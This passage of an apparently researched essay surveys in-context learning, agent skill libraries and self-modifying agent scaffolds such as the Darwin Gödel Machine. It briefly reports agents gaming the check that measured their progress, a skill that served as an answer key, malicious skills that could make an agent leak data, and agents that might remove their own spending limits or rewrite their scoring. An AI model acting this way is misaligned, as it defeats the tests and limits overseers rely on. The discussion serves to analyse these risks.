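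*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) provides the best-known evidence for selection. Min, Lyu and colleagues gave models 16 examples of a task, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, then replaced the correct answers with random ones. If a model learns the task from the examples, the random answers should ruin its performance. Across 26 datasets and six language models, including GPT-3, accuracy usually fell by no more than five percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

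Other changes reduced performance more. When the researchers took the example texts from an unrelated source, performance mostly fell by 3 to 16 points. When they replaced the possible answers with random English words, it fell by 5 to 16 points for models that predicted the answer directly. So the models were using the examples to identify the type of text and the allowed answers, and they seem to have relied on their training for the rest. One of the six models had received extra training in learning from examples, and random answers lowered its performance by less than one point, apparently because that training had taught it to ignore the answers.

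One exception was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, which lost nearly 10% on classification tasks when all the example answers were wrong. The choice of tasks is a more serious limitation. Any model trained on internet text has seen many positive and negative opinions, so it has little need to learn the difference from 16 examples. In the arithmetic example, the model has no such prior knowledge. If the answers to (1, 2) and (2, 4) are swapped, the attention layer computes 0.2 × (4 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 4.8 instead of the correct 6. Min and colleagues showed that models don't learn from examples when they don't need to, but not what models do with a task they have never seen.

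### Longer prompts

Min and colleagues also found that performance hardly improved beyond eight examples. That fits the idea that the model is selecting a task it already knows, since a few examples should be enough to identify one. They suggested that more examples would mainly help a model learn which answer goes with which input.

Researchers could try many more examples once developers had extended the context window. By 2024, models such as GPT-4o could take in 128,000 tokens, about 60 times as many as GPT-3. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that Agarwal and colleagues, among others, then put hundreds or thousands of examples in one prompt and got substantially better results than with a few.

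The same was true of images. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both scored an average of 17% higher with the best number of examples than with none. On a set of satellite photographs, Gemini's accuracy was 38% higher than with no examples and 31% higher than with ten, so most of the gain came after the point where Min's results had levelled off. But on a dataset about drugs, its performance peaked at 40 examples and varied a lot as the number of examples changed.

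*Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024) found a similar division among text tasks. With more examples, Gemini improved steadily on dialogue and knowledge-dependent tasks but did not improve on two reasoning tasks.

One would expect learning to produce a steady gain over hundreds of examples, but selection could produce one too. If the model can already do thousands of tasks that differ only slightly, it may need hundreds of examples to identify the one the user means.

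How much data a user can put in a prompt may matter more to the boundary between developers and users than how the model learns from it. A thousand labelled examples is a small fine-tuning dataset. In 2019, using one required access to the weights and a training run, and a developer could test the result before anyone relied on it. A user can now paste the examples into a prompt and start work at once.

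### Experiments that separate learning from selection

To tell learning from selection, researchers need a task that can't have appeared in the model's training. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls in-context learning "retrieval-based" when the hidden rule behind the prompt appeared in training, even if the particular examples are new, and "true" when the rule itself is new.

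Garg and colleagues had already run a test of this kind on their transformer. A model that only selected would have to answer with one of the 32 million rules from its training. They calculated that the best of these would leave an average error of about 0.2 on a new rule, but their model's measured error with 40 examples was below 0.001. They then trained another model on only 10,000 different rules. The best of those would leave an error of about 0.5, yet this model did about as well as the first. Selection can't explain these results, so at least some transformers with frozen weights learn.

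The same kind of training can also produce a transformer that only selects among rules it was trained on, rather than learning a new one. For example, a model trained on just two rules, *y* = *x* and *y* = 2*x*, might receive the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6). For an input of 3, a model that selects will apply the closer rule, *y* = 2*x*, and answer 6, while a model that learns will infer *y* = 3*x* and answer 9.

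*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) describes how a system can move from one behaviour to the other. It used kernel regression, a much simpler method than a transformer, and 16 training tasks. With little training data, the system learned only the average of the 16 tasks. With more data, it came close to a general solution that also worked on new tasks. With still more, it memorised the 16 tasks, and its error on new tasks rose again. Memorising them reduced its error in training because every training prompt came from one of those tasks.

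If large language models behave in the same way, developers can't rule out that further training will give a model the ability to learn new tasks from its prompts, or take that ability away. But it's far from certain that they do, because the experiment was small and didn't involve language. Garg's results also suggest that a wide enough variety of training tasks prevents the return to memorising.

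The evidence is less clear for language models, because nobody can list every task in their training data. Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 probably learned the word puzzles from scratch, since the puzzles are so artificial, but they couldn't rule out similar ones in its training text. They thought it must have learned translation during training, and suggested that tasks lie on a spectrum between these two cases.

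More recent tests use specially written material. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 contexts containing information that a model was unlikely to have encountered before, such as the laws of an invented country, a new programming language or an altered account of a historical event. They also wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on this information. In results from February 2026, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. In a check without the contexts, the success rate was below 1%, so nearly all the successes must have depended on information in the prompt.

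However, a model that applies the laws of an invented country may be using new information without learning a new skill, relying on an ability to apply laws that it acquired in training. The tasks closest to Garg's are in a category where a model has to find a law in experimental data or work out how a simulated environment behaves, and the average success rate in that category was 11.8%. Later models may well do better, and a low success rate offers less protection than it might seem to, because a user who can recognise a correct answer can keep trying.

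*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) gives a possible reason for the low scores. The researchers gave models new meanings that were defined only in the prompt. Open-weight models, whose internal calculations researchers can examine, often encoded the new meanings there but had trouble using them to complete a task. Even the best commercial reasoning models couldn't use new patterns reliably. If this explanation is right, a test that looks only at a model's answers may underestimate what it has learned from its context.

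*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) suggests how a model could select each step of a task from what it already knows and still do something new overall. It considers tasks that had no chance of appearing whole in the training data but are made up of smaller tasks that did appear. Many of the long jobs people now give to agents are probably like this. The argument depends on an assumption about how the model generalizes beyond its training data, and that data alone can't show whether the assumption is true.

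If this account is correct, selection is less reassuring for testers than it first appeared. Ten known steps can form 100,000 sequences of five. Testers can check each step on its own, but a sequence may fail in ways that no single step does, for instance when one step produces an output that the next was not meant to receive.

These experiments clearly show that a frozen model can learn simple rules it never met in training, which makes it hard to maintain that development is always finished at release. Large language models can learn from a prompt, but this was still unreliable in early 2026, and much of what looks like learning is the model recognizing a task from training. Testers can't easily tell in advance whether a model will learn from a given prompt or recognize a familiar task.

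### What disappears with the context

A model loses the task it picked up from its context once that context is removed. In the arithmetic example, an attention layer with no examples has nothing to add up, so it outputs 0 for an input of 3, whether it had been doubling or tripling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book about agents built on language models, compares this to a loss of long-term memory.

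Losing what the model learned from its prompt is mostly good for safety, because clearing the context returns the model to the state the developer tested, much like Drexler's restart from a saved checkpoint. Developers can't count on undoing a change to the weights as completely unless they kept a copy of the old weights.

But this protection applies less often as contexts last longer. GPT-3's context held about three pages of text. A context of 128,000 tokens holds as much as a novel, so an agent on a long job can keep accumulating information and habits for hours. Short tests start with a nearly empty context and may never reach the conditions in which the agent does most of its work.

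Losing the context can also destroy evidence. Suppose an assistant deletes the wrong files because of a sentence deep in a document it was reading. The weights contain no trace of that sentence, so investigators can reproduce the mistake only if someone kept the whole context.

Users who have put together a thousand good examples won't want to supply them again in every conversation, so developers have a reason to make what the model learns from them permanent. Dherin and colleagues tested one way to do this. For a given context, they calculated the weight changes for up to 100 sample inputs and looked for a single fixed change that approximated them all. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear problems, this "thought patch" also worked well for new inputs, provided it was based on enough samples.

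A simpler way is to leave the weights unchanged and have the scaffold save the text for later runs, as it did with the glossary in the translation example. Clearing the context then no longer restores the product the developer tested.

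## Voyager and later agents that write and keep their own tools

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) described an agent that played the video game Minecraft and saved the programs it wrote that worked. The agent used GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, and nobody changed the model's weights. Apart from its progress in the game, the agent carried only text from one task to the next, consisting of the saved programs and a list of the tasks it had completed or failed.

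Minecraft has no set goal. Players dig up materials and make them into tools, which let them dig up harder materials. A wooden pickaxe leads to stone tools, then iron, then diamond. Voyager's standing instruction was to discover as many diverse things as possible.

### How a skill enters the library

The Voyager paper includes part of the code for one skill, crafting a stone shovel. Before each task, the scaffold gives GPT-4 a description of the agent's inventory, health and surroundings, along with its record so far, and prompts it to propose a next task that isn't too hard. If GPT-4 proposes crafting a stone shovel, the scaffold prompts it again to write a program for the task that later programs can reuse. This second prompt includes basic commands, such as mining a block, and related programs from the library.

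The program fails when the scaffold runs it. An error message from the game shows that the agent needs two more sticks for the shovel and two more planks for the sticks. The scaffold adds this message to the next prompt, and GPT-4 writes a new version that counts the sticks and planks first and chops wood if there are too few. The scaffold also sends programming errors back to GPT-4. One program failed because it referred to an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and GPT-4 changed it to a wooden axe.

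A separate call to GPT-4 then acts as a critic. Given the task and the agent's current state, it judges whether the agent has succeeded and, if not, suggests what to change. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task, but it can return to this one later.

If the critic approves, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the program. Another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and the scaffold stores the program under that embedding. When a new task arrives, GPT-3.5 drafts a rough plan, and the scaffold retrieves the five programs whose embeddings are closest to the embedding of the plan and the latest feedback from the game. A later program for an iron shovel could then call the one for a stone shovel or copy its steps for making sticks.

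Voyager's scaffold and weights stayed fixed while its stored tools grew. In 2019, Drexler had sketched a similar idea, in which an engineering service adds its designs to a library for later work. He didn't specify who would decide what belonged in the library, whereas in Voyager the model that wrote the programs also judged them.

### What the library added

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three other ways of running GPT-4 as an agent. ReAct alternates reasoning with actions, Reflexion adds written reflections on mistakes, and AutoGPT splits a goal into smaller ones. The table gives the average number of prompting rounds each agent took to first make each kind of tool, over three runs of up to 160 rounds.

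| Agent | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Reflexion | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |

Voyager was far ahead of the other agents, but the library explains little of the lead, since Voyager reached stone tools nearly as fast without it. Other parts of the scaffold mattered a great deal. Replacing the proposed tasks with random ones cut the number of different items the agent discovered by 93%, and removing the critic cut it by 73%. The library helped more as the tasks became harder, and without it the agent's discoveries levelled off late in a run. The full agent made one diamond tool in three runs, which is too little evidence to show that the library made diamond tools possible.

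A second experiment tested whether the saved programs helped with new tasks in a new world. The researchers emptied the agent's inventory and set it four such tasks, including making a compass, with a limit of 50 rounds. With the library, Voyager succeeded in all 12 runs and needed an average of 18 to 21 rounds, depending on the task. Without it, Voyager still succeeded in 11 of the 12 runs but needed an average of 26 to 36 rounds. So the library mostly saved time on tasks that GPT-4 and the scaffold could already do.

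AutoGPT failed all 12 runs on its own but succeeded in four when the researchers gave it Voyager's library. AutoGPT's model had not changed, so the ability came from files that another agent had written. Anyone who tested AutoGPT before it received the files would have concluded that it couldn't do these tasks.

Voyager's critic sometimes made mistakes, such as failing to recognise that spider string in the inventory meant the agent had beaten a spider. With a mistake like this, the agent only loses a good program. Approving a faulty program is worse, because later programs may call it. The critic also checked the result in the game, not the code, so a program that made the shovel but wasted most of the agent's wood would probably have passed.

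### A strong model makes the tool and a cheap one uses it

In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write tools and GPT-3.5 Turbo use them. At the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than a fifteenth as much per call as GPT-4.

One task was to find a meeting time that suits everyone. The maker receives three solved examples and writes a general Python function. It then turns three more solved examples into tests and runs the function on them. If a test fails, the maker may correct how the test calls the function but not the function itself. A function that passes goes to the cheap model, along with examples of how to turn a request into a call. The cheap model then only has to pick out the right inputs from each request, and the function computes the answer.

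| Task | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with the tool | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put five objects in order from clues | 66.4% | 79.7% | 88.8% |
| Close a sequence of brackets | 20.4% | 92.2% | 63.6% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 59.2% | 98.3% | 90.9% |
| Schedule a meeting | 18.9% | 100% | 55.6% |

On three of these four tasks, the cheap model with a tool did better than the expensive model without one. The tasks suit the method because each has a short exact algorithm and an answer that a program can check.

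Making the tools was less reliable than using them. GPT-4 produced a scheduling function that passed the tests in three of five attempts, and GPT-3.5 in none. GPT-3.5 failed mainly because its functions were too specific and might work only on the examples it had seen. The three extra examples are meant to catch this, but a function can pass all three and still fail on an unusual calendar.

A third model, the dispatcher, lets the system add tools while it is serving users. If an existing tool fits a request, the dispatcher passes the request to the tool user. If none does, a strong model or a person answers, and the system saves the request until it has enough similar ones to make a new tool. In tests on mixed requests, the dispatcher picked the right tool about 95% of the time and correctly identified whether a new tool was needed about 96% of the time.

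Drexler's division between developer and product reappears here inside a running system, where the tool maker writes a function and tests it before the tool user gets a fixed version. This fits the services model quite well, since one of Drexler's services is the development of new services. But the system's developer has handed over two decisions that Drexler's account of release normally leaves with people. The system chooses which tools to build based on the requests it receives, and it uses three examples to decide whether a tool is good enough.

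### When a tool pays for itself

The saving from a tool depends on how often someone uses it. If making the tool costs *K*, answering one request without it costs *a*, and answering one with it costs *b*, the tool pays once the number of uses *n* satisfies

*n* > *K* / (*a* − *b*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the tool costs $2.10 to make and that each answer costs 15 cents with the strong model or 1 cent with the cheap model and the tool. Each use saves 14 cents, so the system recovers the cost of the tool after 15 uses. After 1,000 uses, it has spent $12.10 instead of $150.

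If only three in five attempts produce a working tool, and failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the expected cost of a working tool rises to $2.10 / 0.6 = $3.50 and the break-even point to 25 uses. If a programmer also spends an hour checking the tool, at $70, the total rises to $73.50 and the break-even point to 525 uses.

In this example, a human check costs 20 times as much as the tool. A company could easily afford the check for a tool that will be used a million times, but not for one that a single office needs 50 times. The formula also leaves out the harm from wrong answers, which is the main reason to pay for a check. Sharing a tool among many users spreads the cost of checking it, much as Drexler's pooled learning spreads the cost of training.

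### Skills and playbooks

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced a common format for such libraries in October 2025. A skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions and, optionally, other documents and programs. At startup the agent loads only each skill's name and description. If a skill looks relevant, the agent reads the full instructions and opens the other files only when it needs them. Anthropic's PDF skill, for example, keeps the instructions for filling in forms in a separate file and includes a program that lists a form's fields. The agent can run this program without reading its code.

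An agent loads most of a skill into its context only when needed, so a library can be far larger than the context window. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million skills in public and partner collections, though some may appear in more than one collection. They had counted 37,000 in January 2026.

People can write skills by hand, but Anthropic also recommends asking its model, Claude, to record successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill as it works. The company hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

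Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, automated much of this process for written advice. Their agent keeps a playbook of short entries, such as useful strategies and common errors. In one call the model attempts a task, in a second it looks for lessons in what happened, and in a third it turns the lessons into new entries. Ordinary code then adds the entries to the playbook. Each entry has counters for how often it helped or misled the agent, and the system removes near-duplicates.

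Adding entries one at a time prevents a failure that occurred when a model rewrote all its notes after each task. At one step, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes. A product that rewrites its own memory can therefore suddenly get worse without any change to its weights or scaffold.

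The playbook improved DeepSeek-V3.1's results on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated email, file storage and other applications. The model's average score rose from 42.4% to 56.1% when it updated the playbook during the test, and to 59.5% when it had also practised beforehand. During the test, it learned from whether its code ran and how the applications responded, without being given the right answers.

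On a financial labelling task that gave no such feedback, the same method lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. When the researchers supplied the correct answers after each attempt, accuracy rose to 76.7%. On a second financial task, involving calculations, the playbook helped even without the answers. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the method depends critically on the quality of the feedback, because without good feedback the model can fill its playbook with false lessons.

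*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets agents improve the procedure for writing the playbook as well as its contents, which makes them more like agents that alter their own control program.

### Tests of self-written skills

In the main experiment of *SkillsBench*, Li and colleagues gave agents skills that people had written or selected for 87 professional tasks, such as analysing flood risk or fixing a security flaw. With these skills, the average success rate across 18 combinations of model and scaffold rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. For three of these combinations, they also tested skills that the agents had written for themselves.

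| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Skills curated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The self-written skills made all three agents worse, but the advice in them wasn't necessarily bad. The researchers examined a small sample of runs, chosen for their extreme results. In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini runs, the agent never opened the skills, so their content can't have affected the outcome. In one Claude run, writing the skill took effort away from the task.

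Some skills contained mistakes presented as fact. One gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agents that followed it reported a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Ten days after the runs, however, the benchmark's maintainers changed the scoring program to accept the millimetre reading too, so the task's instructions may have been ambiguous. The clearest success was also misleading, because the agent had written down the exact faults in the program it was about to repair. That skill was effectively an answer key and would have been useless for any other program.

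*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a much smaller loss on an earlier edition of the benchmark, where self-written skills lowered success by an average of 1.3 points. The benchmark's tasks have changed between versions, so the results of different papers are not directly comparable (*Evolve Where It Matters*, 2026).

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) tested model-written skills by putting their full text directly into the prompt, so the agents didn't have to find them. Across 56 data-science tasks and nine model configurations, the skills brought no significant improvement over the task description alone. Agents' failure to find their skills therefore can't be the whole problem, although these agents had only one attempt and couldn't revise their work after seeing the results.

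The results look less contradictory given what the agents knew when they wrote their tools. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) distinguishes between skills that come from experience and skills that an agent writes from a task description. Voyager saved a program only after it had run successfully, and the tool maker worked from solved examples. The agents in *SkillsBench* had to write skills without solving the task, so they had little chance to discover their mistakes.

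Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2026) provide some support for this explanation in *SkillAxe*. They also found that skills written by a model gave no measurable gain on SkillsBench. They then had the model diagnose and revise its skills by checking, for example, whether an agent used a skill at the right moment and followed its instructions. These revisions closed 47% to 67% of the gap to human-written skills, though the model had no correct answers to learn from. On a separate set of spreadsheet tasks, a library of 22 skills drawn from past runs raised the success rate from 16% to 52%. The researchers were testing their own method, so the results need independent confirmation, but they suggest that self-written skills are weak at least partly because of how agents write them.

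A larger skill library isn't necessarily better, even when people wrote the skills. In *SkillsBench*, agents gained 19 points on tasks with two or three curated skills but only 10 on tasks with four or more, though the two groups of tasks may have differed in other ways. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested the effect more directly by mixing the right skills with irrelevant ones from a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially even though the right skills were available. An agent that keeps saving skills may therefore make its earlier ones harder to use.

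### Who checks a tool and who receives it

Voyager, the tool-maker system and the playbook all let an agent reuse what they store without a person's approval. Each relies instead on a model's judgement, feedback from running code, or both. Commercial products leave more of the checking to people. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to read the files in any other skill before using it, because a malicious skill could direct an agent to leak data. Users can ignore this advice, and it concerns skills from strangers more than those written by a user's own agent.

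Anyone who finds a bad entry in a skill can delete it, but judging whether an edit improves the skill takes more work. *SkillLens* (2026) interviewed or observed five people who build or maintain skills, and concluded that a model can suggest changes and collect evidence, but a person still has to interpret the trade-offs.

Where a new tool is saved determines whether other copies of the agent receive it. A file in one user's folder stays there until someone copies it. Replit's coding agent can package a skill as a download, but a person must upload the file before the rest of the workspace can use it. The code editor Zed lets users send each other skills as links, and the recipient can read the skill's full text before choosing to install it.

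The owner of an organisation's Anthropic account can also provide a skill to everyone in the organisation, and a custom skill uploaded through Anthropic's API becomes available across the workspace. If a company lets an agent upload skills this way, the agent can supply its own tools to every other agent in the workspace. Those tools would reach as many agents as Drexler's pooled upgrades, but without the central test he expected to come first.

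## The Darwin Gödel Machine and agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Voyager could add programs to its library but couldn't change the scaffold that ran them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removed this limit for coding agents. These agents read, write and run software, and a scaffold is software, so they can edit their own.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for practical AI systems, so the DGM tests each change instead. It also keeps a population of variants, as in Darwinian evolution. The models' weights stay frozen, and only the Python program around the models evolves.

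### How the search works

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM separately on two benchmarks. SWE-bench takes its tasks from problems reported in open-source Python projects, and an agent passes if its code changes satisfy tests it hasn't seen. Polyglot has programming exercises in six languages.

Each run starts with an archive that holds one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing or overwriting whole files. The run lasts 80 rounds, and each round produces one new agent.

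A round begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. An agent with a success rate of *a* and *n* working children gets the weight

weight = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. The first factor favours agents that do well, and the second favours agents the search has seldom used. Suppose the archive holds an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children, another that solves 40% and has none, and a third that solves 20% and has none. Their chances are about 24%, 65% and 11%, so the search is most likely to try the promising agent it has neglected.

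A separate model, OpenAI's o1, is then given the parent's code, the record of a task the parent failed and the hidden tests for that task. It uses these to identify a weakness in the parent and describe one general improvement. The parent makes this improvement in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.

The DGM tests each child agent on 10 tasks and, if it does well enough, on 50 more. In the SWE-bench run, it also tested the strongest agents on another 140. A child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. About half of the children in the SWE-bench run met this condition.

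### Scores and edits

The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so part of the larger gain was probably specific to the tasks used to select the best agent. The SWE-bench result may be biased in a similar way, because its 200 tasks were also used in the search.

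The edits were ordinary software engineering. One agent gained the ability to view selected lines of a file. A descendant replaced the overwrite command with one that swaps a single passage for another and fails if the passage appears more than once, and many later agents built on that version. Another edit made the agent try again, up to three times, if its solution was empty or changed only test files. The search also produced an agent that wrote several solutions and had a model choose the best.

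A hand-built agent, OpenHands, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the DGM roughly matched what skilled people had built. The DGM started from a scaffold that Zhang and colleagues had deliberately kept simple, which left many easy improvements to find.

### Which parts of the search mattered

To see what each part contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran versions of the DGM with one part changed.

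| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the search made almost no progress, since one bad edit spoiled every later agent. Always choosing the best agent worked better but still fell well short of the full method. The winner on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents, and a search that always picked the leader would have passed them over.

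The third row is the most relevant to Drexler's argument that AI can improve without any system improving itself. In that version, a fixed developer edits the products. It achieved 19 of the 30 points that the full DGM gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, or roughly 60% of the improvement. Self-modification contributed the rest. The full DGM's SWE-bench score comes from a single run, so some of the difference there may be luck. On Polyglot, three runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its 10-point advantage is less likely to be luck.

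### Transfer to other models

Zhang and colleagues then put other models into the starting scaffold and the evolved one.

| Benchmark and model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
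| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper concludes that the improvements generalize across models. The SWE-bench results support this, but on Polyglot the other two models gained little more than a point. Much of what the search found there may have compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench also raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, nearly matching the scaffold evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot scaffold raised the SWE-bench score only slightly, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

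### A development process without a human developer

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Although its agents edit themselves, the DGM is still a development process by Drexler's standard, because it scores each version before anyone could use it. The agents can't edit the parts of the program that choose parents, keep the archive and run the tests. A company could take the best agent from the archive, freeze it, test it further and release it as a fixed product. Zhang and colleagues didn't use the agents for real software work. They kept the agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every edit and its ancestry.

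In the DGM, no person approves an edit before the next generation builds on it, and the score measures only coding success. An edit that made an agent handle passwords less securely would survive if it also helped the agent solve more tasks. In a side experiment with a different objective, some agents gamed the check that measured their progress. A developer who wanted to release an evolved agent would therefore need tests that the search had never used.

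### Live-SWE-agent makes its tools on the job

In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) had the agent revise its scaffold during the user's task instead of beforehand. They started from mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that only lets a model run commands, and made two additions. The opening instructions explain how to write a tool as a small script and state that the tool need not be useful beyond the current task. After each step, the scaffold adds a message asking the model to consider whether a new or better tool would help.

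One task concerned Open Library, a book catalogue whose records use a specialised format called MARC. The agent wrote a script that turns these records into readable text, and used it to inspect the project's test files. A developer probably wouldn't have thought to include such a tool in advance. Other tools the agent wrote improve on standard commands. For example, the usual command for replacing text reports success even when it can't find the text, but the agent's editing tool prints a warning.

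Xia and colleagues tested the agent on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the checked version of the benchmark that the DGM also used.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% |

The gains of 3 to 5 points added little to the average cost per task, which fell by a cent with GPT-5 and rose by at most 12 cents with the other models.

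An ablation tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 50 of the tasks. The agent solved 62% without making tools, 64% with only the opening instructions and 76% with the reminders as well. It made almost as many tools without the reminders (2.9 per task, against 3.3 with them), so the reminders may have helped it choose better which tools to make. But each task is worth two points in this sample, and the overall gain of 14 points is about three times the gain on the full benchmark.

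The same method can make a weaker model perform much worse. GPT-5 nano's score on those 50 tasks fell from 44% to 14%, because it didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. A developer who kept the same scaffold but switched to a cheaper model, relying on the earlier test, would have shipped a much worse product.

### Change before use and change during use

Live-SWE-agent runs each new tool as soon as it has written it, without testing it separately first. Its search tool, for example, shows only the first 20 matches to save space in the context. If a programming error occurs in 21 places and the tool's output doesn't show that a match was left out, the agent may fix 20 of them and stop. The project's own tests or a person reviewing the fix might catch the remaining error, but neither would check the tool itself.

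Testing each tool first would cost too much. Scoring one DGM agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, while Live-SWE-agent spent an average of 68 cents per task with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Models and prices differ between the two, but one such test would cost around 500 times as much as the task itself. The DGM's whole $22,000 search would add about two cents per task if spread over a million later tasks.

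Developers can still test the procedure that makes the tools, as they could with the network that learned to play slot machines. A result of 75.4% on 500 tasks is good evidence of performance on similar tasks in similar software, but it doesn't show that any particular tool is reliable.

Two features of the design also limit the risk. Live-SWE-agent discards its tools when the task ends, so a bad tool can't affect the next user. The agent could already run any command in its environment, so the scripts it writes give it no new permissions.

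Xia and colleagues describe this as an agent evolving its own scaffold, but they count tools as part of the scaffold, and the control loop around the model doesn't change. They would like future versions to revise the loop and the standing instructions too, and to save useful tools for later tasks. An agent that can revise the loop could remove the reminders or its own spending limit unless something it can't change enforces them, and saving tools would carry each untested change into later tasks.

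### Hyperagents and the editable improver

People wrote the DGM's diagnosis step, in which o1 suggests what to improve, specifically for coding, and it stayed fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does tasks and another that rewrites the whole program, including the rewriting part. The model's weights, the method for choosing parent agents and the scoring stayed fixed in the main experiments.

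On Polyglot, the hyperagents did about as well as the DGM, improving from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The more informative experiments were outside coding, where being good at the task doesn't imply being good at editing programs. In one, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, they wrote the reward rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median test scores over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

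| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| DGM as designed for coding | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DGM with its diagnosis step adapted by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The zeros exaggerate the improvement on paper decisions, because the starting agent failed by answering in the wrong format. The difference between the hyperagents and the adapted DGM also wasn't statistically significant. An editable improver therefore did at least roughly as well as one that people had adapted to each task, without needing that work. This weakens the commercial case for keeping a human-designed development process separate from the product, though the evidence is only five runs on two tasks.

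The hyperagents also wrote themselves a performance tracker and a memory. In one saved note, a hyperagent recorded that a version had become too lenient, accepting 94% of papers, and attributed this to an over-correction in the previous edit. The next version had stricter rejection criteria.

These habits carried over to a new task, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, an improver from the earlier runs had produced a grader that scored 0.620, while the starting improver had made no progress. Earlier experience mostly made progress faster. When the researchers allowed 200 rounds and let the improver keep changing, hyperagents that began from scratch reached 0.610 and those with earlier experience reached 0.640, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

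"Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents" also describes preliminary work on letting the system change how it chooses parents, and names the scoring process as another part that future versions might edit. If an agent could rewrite its own scoring, a high score would no longer be evidence that a change had helped, and the DGM would largely stop resembling ordinary development.

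### Automatic scaffold search

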